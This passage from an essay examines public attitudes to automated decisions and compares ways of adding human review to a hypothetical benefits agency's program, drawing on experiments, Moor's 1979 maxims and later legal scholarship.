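Because John always lost, his story can't show how people react when they win. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022) compared consumers' reactions to acceptances and rejections in ten studies. An acceptance pleased people less if it came from an algorithm, but for rejections it made less difference who had decided. They suggest that people find it easier to take credit for an acceptance if a human gave it, but can explain away a rejection from either. One would expect the opposite result if people minded the absence of a human mainly when they lost. But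 a rejected customer usually has much less at stake than the warehouse worker, and reactions to a company are not the same as judgments of fairness.

People's attitudes also depend on the human's role in the decision. In a 2026 hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, adding a human to the decision made job seekers about 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent had about the same effect, although it would spare 200 of every 1,000 qualified applicants. A right to have a human review a rejection added 16 points, while an independent audit for bias added only 7. The older aversion to machine decisions had therefore not disappeared by 2026.

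It is less clear what the job seekers wanted from the human. In some of the systems, the AI made suggestions and a human decided about every applicant. In others, the AI screened applicants first and a human decided only about those who passed. Job seekers preferred the first kind by only 3 percentage points. If they wanted a human to consider their own applications, the preference should have been much stronger. Perhaps many respondents didn't notice the difference, since both descriptions ended with the words "human decides".

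Other research suggests that a human who only supervises does less to make a decision seem fair. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on loans by Yurrita and colleagues, in which adding a supervising human did not affect how fair people thought the decision was. They also cite Lyons and colleagues (2022), who found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. An agency therefore can't assume that claimants will find its automated decisions fairer because a human supervises them.

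In an online experiment with 336 people for a master's thesis, however, Jung found no significant difference in perceived fairness between a human and an algorithm, and participants trusted the algorithm more. One thesis is weak evidence against several larger experiments, but it suggests that the aversion depends on the setting.

### Talking to the machine

Most of these experiments describe a machine that scores or sorts people. Language models can hold a conversation, which might answer the complaint that people can't negotiate with a machine. The largest test so far is *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel's study of 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm randomly assigned some applicants to a human interviewer and others to an AI voice agent, and let a third group choose. Of those given the choice, 78 percent picked the AI. Applicants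 rated both kinds of interview similarly, and those interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers.

These were real applicants with something to lose, so their choices are better evidence than ratings of John Smith's bail hearing. But human recruiters assessed all the interviews and decided whom to hire, as the applicants may have expected. Some may also have chosen the AI because it was more convenient or less intimidating. The experiment shows that many people are willing to speak to a machine about something important, but not that they would accept its decision. This is consistent with Bigman and Gray's finding that people object less to a machine that only advises.

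People sometimes rate machines as more compassionate than humans. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people across four experiments compared written replies to someone's personal experience. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis line responders, even when they knew which replies came from the AI.

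A different design gives nearly the opposite result. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues gave 6,282 people AI-written replies to their own emotional situations, and labelled some of the replies as human. People found a reply more empathic and supportive if they believed a human had written it. Both results can be true, because AI may write better replies than most humans while people still value the same reply less when they believe AI wrote it.

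Neither study involved a consequential decision. A person can reply kindly to someone whose father has died without giving anything up, but an agency that sends an equally kind letter to the warehouse worker is also taking away her income. She might appreciate the tone, but she might also find the letter worse than a curt refusal because it expresses concern that nobody at the agency felt.

### From felt unfairness to real unfairness

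A critic of machine decisions might use these findings as follows:

1. People feel that machine decisions are unfair.
2. If people feel that a kind of decision is unfair, it is unfair.
3. Therefore, machine decisions are unfair.

The first premise is roughly true on average, though not for every task or procedure. The second is false, because people can misjudge whether a decision was fair. A football fan may feel that a referee was unfair to award a penalty against his team, and a video replay may show that he was wrong. People can also fail to recognize an unfair decision. Some of Robodebt's victims may have paid without complaint because they trusted the agency's arithmetic, but the debts were still unlawful.

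Feelings can also change while the procedure stays the same. If people stopped minding machine judges by 2040, the second premise would imply that the same algorithm was unfair in 2020 and fair in 2040. Huq expects at least the wish to deal with a human to weaken. The job seekers in 2026 showed little sign of this, since their preference for a human did not clearly depend on whether an AI had evaluated them before.

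A careful critic would treat people's feelings about machine decisions as evidence of a problem but not proof. Those who receive the decisions may notice faults that the system's designers miss. If employees say that an algorithm ignores whatever it can't count, for example, the employer should check whether it does. If it does, the complaint is justified, and the fault would matter even if nobody had felt it. If a newer program reads everything in the file and uses it well, the complaint no longer applies, and the feeling counts for much less unless people have another reason for it.

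Feelings are weaker evidence for the intrinsic view that a correct decision wrongs someone because no human made it. Beliefs about the machine's performance, specifically its accuracy and thoroughness, seem to explain more than half of the gap in the robot court. Job seekers' preferences fit the intrinsic view better, since they did not value a human more when errors were common. However, they may have doubted that the human would correct those errors.

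### Acceptance and legitimacy

A good reply is that acceptance matters even when people are mistaken. Chen and colleagues cite the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people obey the law partly because they regard it as fair. If claimants think the benefits agency is unfair, they may be less honest with it, and then even an accurate program will work badly. The strength of this argument depends on how people behave. The robot court experiments measured opinions about a stranger's case, so they can't show that a difference of half a point makes anyone break the law.

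The moral version of the reply, which does not depend on obedience, is that people in a democracy are entitled to a say in the institutions that govern them and don't have to prove that their choice makes the fewest mistakes. Citizens may keep juries because they want to be judged by one another. They could require human judges for the same reason, and a government that replaced those judges against the citizens' wishes would do wrong even if the machines were better. This seems right, but it shows that imposing the machines would be illegitimate, not that their decisions would be unfair, and the objection would disappear if voters chose the machines.

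Popular support for a procedure also does not show that it is fair. Most white Mississippians in 1955 may have accepted all-white juries, but that did not make the juries fair to anyone else. If caseworkers deny claims from more sick people than a computer program would, voters who prefer caseworkers are choosing a risk that falls mostly on other people.

It also matters how an agency obtains people's acceptance. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) found that people considered a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to affect the decision. People may value being heard for its own sake, but an agency could exploit this by letting refused claimants talk to a sympathetic chatbot with no influence over the decision. Their satisfaction would mean little if it vanished once they learned this. A better test of legitimacy is whether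 people would still accept the procedure if they knew how it worked. Rubber-stamping would often fail that test, because people who value a human in the loop presumably expect the human to read the file.

People can also use a system without accepting it. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers how legitimate they considered AI hiring and whether they would apply to employers that used it. On a scale from 1 to 5, legitimacy averaged 2.85 and willingness to apply 3.24. About 8 percent doubted that such hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. Job seekers can at least look for another employer, but the warehouse worker has only one benefits agency, so we can't infer what she thinks of its program from the fact that she filed a claim.

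### What people mean by "inhuman"

These experiments asked about fairness, acceptability or compassion, and a decision can be unfair without being inhuman. They therefore did not test whether most people call every automated decision inhuman. If most people do, perhaps that is what the word means, which would support the definitional argument.

The interviews in the study by Binns and colleagues don't support the idea that removing the human makes a decision inhumane. One participant called the computer rude and thought one of its cut-offs was mean. People don't call things rude just for not being human. The participant was holding the computer to a standard of behaviour that people normally apply to each other, and a computer could presumably have met it by being more considerate. Another participant called a decision "cold" but understandable from the business's point of view.

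The research on compassion counts against the definition more directly. People who knew that an AI had written a reply still rated it more compassionate than a human's. They may have meant only that it read like something a compassionate person would write, but they still applied "compassionate", a word close in meaning to "humane", to something they knew was not human.

A survey could test the definition properly. It would describe an automated decision that was correct, carefully explained and kind in its effects, such as a program's approval of the warehouse worker's claim within an hour, and ask whether the decision was inhuman. It would also ask whether the statement "no human made this decision, but it wasn't inhuman" contradicts itself. If most people saw a contradiction, that would be good evidence about what the word means. If they saw none but still thought automated decisions were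 usually inhuman, they would be expressing an opinion about such decisions, which could be right or wrong.

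## Where a human is best placed in the process

The job seekers Wang and colleagues questioned hardly distinguished between a human who decides on every applicant and one who sees only those the AI has passed. But in the second arrangement, no human reads the applications the AI screens out.

The benefits agency's figures help to compare the points in the process where a human could be placed. Suppose more of its 10,000 claimants qualify than in the earlier examples, so the program grants 8,000 claims and refuses 2,000, including the warehouse worker's. It still makes 1,000 mistakes, wrongly refusing 400 claims and wrongly granting 600. The reviewers still reverse 30 percent of the wrong decisions they see and 5 percent of the right ones.

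### Approving every case

If reviewers must approve every decision, claimants get a human's attention without asking for it, which protects people who are too ill to complain or don't know that a program was involved. But the reviewers would correct 300 decisions and introduce errors into 450, and a single full-time reviewer would have less than ten minutes for each file. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), the policy researcher Ben Green sees both problems in the oversight of Gmail's spam protection, where overseers have little time for many cases and people may be bad at judging which accounts to ban. Hiring more reviewers would solve only the shortage of time.

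Reviewing only the refusals works better. The reviewers correct 120 wrong decisions and reverse 80 right ones, for a net gain of 40. If they review only the grants, they correct 180 and reverse 370, a net loss of 190. In both cases, they are six times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, so review produces a net gain only when there are fewer than six right decisions for every wrong one. There are four among the refusals and more than twelve among the grants.

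The 120 wrongful refusals that reviewers correct give sick people an income. The 80 correct refusals they overturn give claimants money they aren't entitled to, at the public's expense. A reviewer who sees only refusals can't take a benefit away from anyone who qualifies. Reviewing the grants would stop 180 wrongful payments but take the benefit away from 370 people who qualify for it. An agency that worries mainly about fraud might still review them, but it would have to accept that about two people wrongly lose their benefit for each wrongful payment it stops.

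### Review on request

Waiting for claimants to object is much cheaper, and it can also be more accurate. Suppose that half of the wrongly refused claimants ask for a review, but only a tenth of the rightly refused ones do. The reviewers then open 360 files, correct 60 decisions and spoil 8. The net gain of 52 is larger than the gain from reading all 2,000 refusals. Claimants know facts about their own lives that are missing from the program's data, so their requests can lead reviewers to the mistakes. They may also send new evidence, which should help reviewers catch more than 30 percent of the mistakes in the files they open.

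Human review on request helps only those who ask for it. If 5 percent of refused claimants object, as Cigna expected of its patients, then 20 of the 400 wrongly refused people object and 6 get their money. The 380 who never ask may include people who are in hospital, can't follow the letter, or assume that an official letter must be right.

Some people harmed by an automated decision don't know there is anything to object to. In their 2023 blueprint for regulating algorithms at work (reprinted with Adams-Prassl (2025), *Should we ban automated decisions?*), the Oxford lawyer Jeremias Adams-Prassl and four colleagues give the example of a job applicant who never gets an interview. Other harms are too small for one person to spend time contesting, and a systematic error may be visible only to someone who can compare many decisions. The blueprint would therefore let workers' representatives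 see the data and bring complaints for whole groups. Otherwise an employer can settle with the few people who sue and leave the fault in place.

A claimants' charity could do similar work for the warehouse worker. The agency could also call everyone it refuses and ask whether the program has missed something. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls would take about 333 hours, a fifth of one reviewer's working year. But some people won't answer, and they may include the most seriously ill.

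### Opting out and excluding machines

A right to opt out of automated decisions serves claimants who want to deal with a person or expect the program to misunderstand them. The agency then has to keep trained caseworkers available without knowing how many claimants will opt out. If few do, the caseworkers will get little practice, and if many do, a queue will form. If the program answers today and a caseworker takes eight months, a claimant without savings has little choice.

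The American law professor Cary Coglianese thinks in The Regulatory Review that many people would prefer the machine, especially when the human alternative is perfunctory or takes years. His example is eBay's automated tool for resolving disputes, whose users are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. But losing an income is much more serious than a disputed purchase, and it is easier to leave eBay than a benefits agency.

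Excluding machines protects people who would never think of opting out, but it gives up whatever the machines did better. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program that predicted which water pipes were defective. Huq reports that the city went back to human decisions under pressure from the community and then found far fewer defective pipes. The program made predictions about pipes, not people, but residents were left with the defective pipes that humans missed.

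Adams-Prassl and his colleagues would require a human in only one type of employment decision, dismissal. They argue that dismissal is uniquely harmful, that employment law already needs an identifiable moment at which it happens, and that the exceptions in Article 22 leave it unclear whether an employer may automate it. They also expect reviewers to rubber-stamp decisions if a law requires a human for a large share of them. Their rule would let software advise the manager, so it is the milder form of exclusion. The EU has since adopted a similar rule for people who work through digital platforms, drawing on their blueprint, according to the University of Oxford's *The algorithmic boss*. The benefits agency might likewise reserve accusations of fraud for humans and automate ordinary refusals.

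It is becoming harder to tell whether an organisation obeys such a rule. *The right to human decision* warns that people who decide with AI's help will make the distinction between human and machine decisions less clear. For example, a caseworker may paste a 60-page file into a chatbot and decide the claim after seeing only the facts included in its summary.

### Referring uncertain or unusual cases

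The agency could instead let the program decide the easy claims and pass the difficult ones, usually those with scores close to the cut-off, to a person. Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 refusals are close, and that 200 of these are wrong. If reviewers see only these 500, they fix 60 wrong refusals and wrongly overturn 15, for a net gain of 45 correct decisions. In the other 1,500, they would fix 60 and wrongly overturn 65, so an agency that cares only about accuracy should not have those reviewed.

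But the warehouse worker's file is among the 1,500, because her score is well below the cut-off. Referring uncertain cases to a reviewer doesn't catch errors the program makes with high confidence. It also assumes that reviewers can judge the uncertain cases, which may be difficult for humans too.

Referring unusual cases to a human is meant to catch some of these confident mistakes. A post on the University of Oxford's practical ethics blog argues that there are limits to how bad a sensible person's wrong decision will be, whereas even a simple algorithm can do something bizarre in unusual circumstances. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs that set their prices based on each other's, and the price of an academic book about flies rose above $23 million. Neither program flagged any uncertainty, but a rule that referred unusual prices to a human would have stopped them early.

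Unusual claims are harder to detect. The agency could refer any claim that has few close matches among past files, but an eleven-week job looks ordinary in the data. The warehouse worker's case is different because of her employer's letter, which the program doesn't read. It would help if people such as the clerk who opens the post or the claimant's doctor could also refer cases for review.

The table compares these arrangements, using the invented figures for requests and uncertain cases and assuming that reviewers always perform equally well.

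| Decisions that a human reviews | Files | Repaired | Spoiled | People who qualify but end up refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 450 | 650 |
| All grants | 8,000 | 180 | 370 | 770 |
| All refusals | 2,000 | 120 | 80 | 280 |
| Refusals near the cut-off | 500 | 60 | 15 | 340 |
| Refusals that claimants dispute | 360 | 60 | 8 | 340 |

Review on request gives the largest gain in accuracy, but reviewing every refusal leaves the fewest qualified people without a benefit. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful grant should pay for the extra time it takes to review every refusal.

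### Controlling the program instead of the cases

Humans can also let the program decide individual claims and control the program itself. They write its rules, set the cut-off, re-examine a sample of its decisions and withdraw it if it performs badly. If someone discovers that it ignores employers' letters, correcting it helps every later claimant who has one, whereas overriding a single refusal helps one person.

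Reviewers can help improve the program if they report why they overrode its decisions. If twenty overrides all mention an employer's letter, for example, somebody should change the program. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* recommends treating reviewers as part of an organisation's whole decision process instead of as separate checkers.

Finding out which decisions in the sample were wrong is the expensive part, since someone has to investigate those claims more thoroughly than an ordinary reviewer would. This kind of control also works only if the people in charge want to know about errors. The officials behind Robodebt went ahead despite legal advice against the scheme.

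Green (2021) argues that policies requiring human oversight let agencies and software vendors avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. He therefore wants to put the burden of proof on the agency. It would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and give empirical evidence for any human oversight it relies on. The public would have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could start using the algorithm.

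The benefits agency could produce such evidence by giving its reviewers old files, with the program's drafts attached, after a panel had established the right answers, but it would need a lot of files. With 500 refusals, of which 100 were wrong, the reviewers would on average correct 30 of the wrong refusals and overturn 20 of the right ones. By chance, the result could easily be anywhere from a net loss of 2 correct decisions to a net gain of 22, so the agency might not be able to tell whether the reviewers do any good. With 2,000 refusals, it probably could. The agency would also have to repeat the test, because reviewers might work more carefully during it than they would two years later with a backlog.

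### Better decisions instead of human ones

Huq and Coglianese, like Green, write about government decisions, but they criticize the right to a human decision itself. Huq argues that if a program is flawed, the state owes people "a better machine decision rather than a reliably unreliable human one". He would give them a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a program is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20 percent of the claimants given a 20 percent chance of qualifying do qualify. Huq's standard also includes due process, privacy and equality. Coglianese adds that agencies should design their programs thoughtfully, test them before use and audit them repeatedly. He expects that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision where it is better than a human's.

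Adams-Prassl doesn't think one rule can suit consumer finance, healthcare, public services and employment. He would ban automation only for particular decisions and involve humans at other points in the process for the rest. The people a system will affect help to shape it (before the loop) and can challenge individual decisions (after the loop), while somebody regularly reviews the effects of the whole system (above the loop). By 2026 he had concluded in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the general right had failed, but *Regulating AI at Work* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) still includes human oversight among the aims of its policy options.

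Defenders of the right can reply that good statistics for a population may leave a single person with nobody to turn to. Suppose 100 claimants have the warehouse worker's score and 20 of them qualify. A program that gives each a 20 percent chance is perfectly calibrated, yet it refuses all 100. If she is one of the 20, an audit will count her as part of an acceptable error rate. Improving the program next year won't return the flat she has lost. A background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, and she needed one official who would look into her case.

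This is a good reply to anyone who would rely on testing and audits alone. It is much weaker against Adams-Prassl, whose humans after the loop are there to help people like her. It also doesn't support having a human approve every case, because she needs someone she can reach who has the time and authority to correct a mistake. Huq would object that people the program rightly refused will also ask for help, and that reviewers can't easily tell them from people it wrongly refused. This matters less than he fears with the agency's reviewers, because 120 of their 200 overrides would be right even if all 2,000 refused claimants asked. He could be right about less skilful reviewers, which is a reason to measure how reviewers perform.

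### Moor's three dubious maxims

In 1979 Moor rejected three general rules about what computers may decide. He called them "dubious maxims" and thought each was plausible but could sometimes make things worse if followed.

One maxim is that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. Moor granted that people enjoy running their own lives, and that a computer that decided which shoe they put on first would make life worse even if it decided competently. But if computers could save many lives by making medical decisions, he saw a powerful moral argument for letting them. The maxim covers both the wish to decide for other people and the wish to decide for oneself. A doctor who wants to keep diagnosing patients has a weak case if some of them would die of her mistakes. The case is much stronger for a patient who wants to decide whether to have a dangerous operation, even if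 a computer would choose better. The maxim is therefore more convincing for decisions about one's own life. That doesn't help the warehouse worker, who won't decide her own claim under any of the arrangements.

Moor also rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. Some factory work and long space journeys are so boring, slow or dangerous that it might be better to spare people from them, even if the computer did the job somewhat worse. But at the benefits agency, automation would spare the reviewers boredom at the claimants' expense, since the claimants would suffer from the additional mistakes. Saving time is a better reason to automate, because claimants benefit from it too. Someone without savings might reasonably prefer a program that is wrong in 10 percent of cases and answers today to a caseworker who is wrong in 8 percent and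 takes eight months.

The maxim Moor found most reasonable was that computers should never make decisions humans cannot override. He gave a counterexample in which accident rates soar when people override computer-driven cars, but this doesn't quite refute the maxim. Passengers would mostly take over when something already seemed to be going wrong, so accidents might be common after overrides even if the overrides made them less likely.

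Moor's argument depends on overrides causing more deaths than they prevent. Suppose that these cars would kill 1,000 people a year if nobody could intervene, and that overrides prevent 100 of those deaths but cause 400 others. Removing the steering wheel would then save a net 300 lives a year. It would also kill 100 people whom a passenger could have saved, which is the most painful version of the defenders' complaint about population statistics. Still, it is hard to see why those 100 deaths should count for more than the 400 that overrides cause.

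But even if cars had no steering wheels, a regulator could order them all off the road after a faulty software update. Moor's example is no reason to give up this power. He also held that people have a continuing responsibility to question a computer's competence, which would be pointless if nobody could act on the answer. The maxim is more defensible if it applies to the system as a whole and leaves open whether humans can override each decision.

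The comparison with cars is also weaker for benefits decisions, because a reviewer doesn't have to override a refusal within seconds. A second reviewer can check the override before it takes effect, and the agency can allow overrides only in the claimant's favour. These safeguards can keep most of the good that human intervention does, with less of the harm.

### Who sets the values

The only limit Moor accepted was that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them matter most. We judge every other decision by these values, so if a computer changed them, we would have no further standard by which to judge it. His examples were a computer that promoted the welfare of computers to the detriment of humans, and one that treated inconsistency as a sign of good reasoning. He thought this limit would rule out very little, because people rarely change their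 basic values.

The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025) disagrees. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, she argues that computers can't be kept from choosing values, because of what values are and how closely they are tied to the decisions computers make.

The benefits agency's cut-off shows why this is a serious objection. Suppose that the score is the probability *p* that a claimant qualifies, and that a wrongful refusal is *k* times as bad as a wrongful grant. Refusing her does expected harm of *pk*, and granting the benefit does expected harm of 1 − *p*. The agency should therefore grant it if

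*p* > 1/(1 + *k*)

If a wrongful refusal and an undeserved payment are equally bad, the cut-off for granting the benefit is a 50 percent chance that the claimant is entitled to it. If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad, the cut-off is 20 percent, and a claimant with a score of 30 percent gets the benefit. If the agency lets the software find the cut-off that produces the fewest mistakes, it will weigh the two mistakes equally. Its decisions will then depend on ranking the loss of a sick person's income as no worse than an undeserved payment, though nobody asked for that ranking.

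Moor could answer that officials can choose *k* themselves, publish it and let voters object. That is a good answer for this program, and Johnson's "not possible" seems too strong. It works less well for a language model that accepts late forms from anyone with a good reason. Suppose one claimant missed the deadline because she was nursing a dying friend, another because he was looking after his dog, and a third because he couldn't face opening the envelope. The model has to decide how much each reason should count, and nobody has written down how to do that. Thousands of these decisions amount to a policy, even though a single one hardly sets society's values.

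*What machines shouldn't do* argues more strictly that machines should not make evaluations at all, because they lack moral agency, they would be in a position to change our values, and current AI can't supply the considerations by which people judge an evaluation. This supports Moor's limit but not his view that it leaves most decisions to computers. If judging an excuse counts as an evaluation, the model could check dates and medical records but could not decide whether to accept the late form.

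A less drastic solution is to let the model decide whether to excuse late forms and have people regularly examine the values its decisions imply. A panel that included claimants could read 50 of the forms a month, accepted and rejected, and say which excuses it would have treated differently. Testers who count only factual mistakes would miss these disagreements, because the model may have got the facts about the man with the dog right and still given his reason less weight than the public would. If the panel objected to his refusal, the agency would have to decide whether to change the instructions, reopen his claim, or defend the refusal as its own policy.
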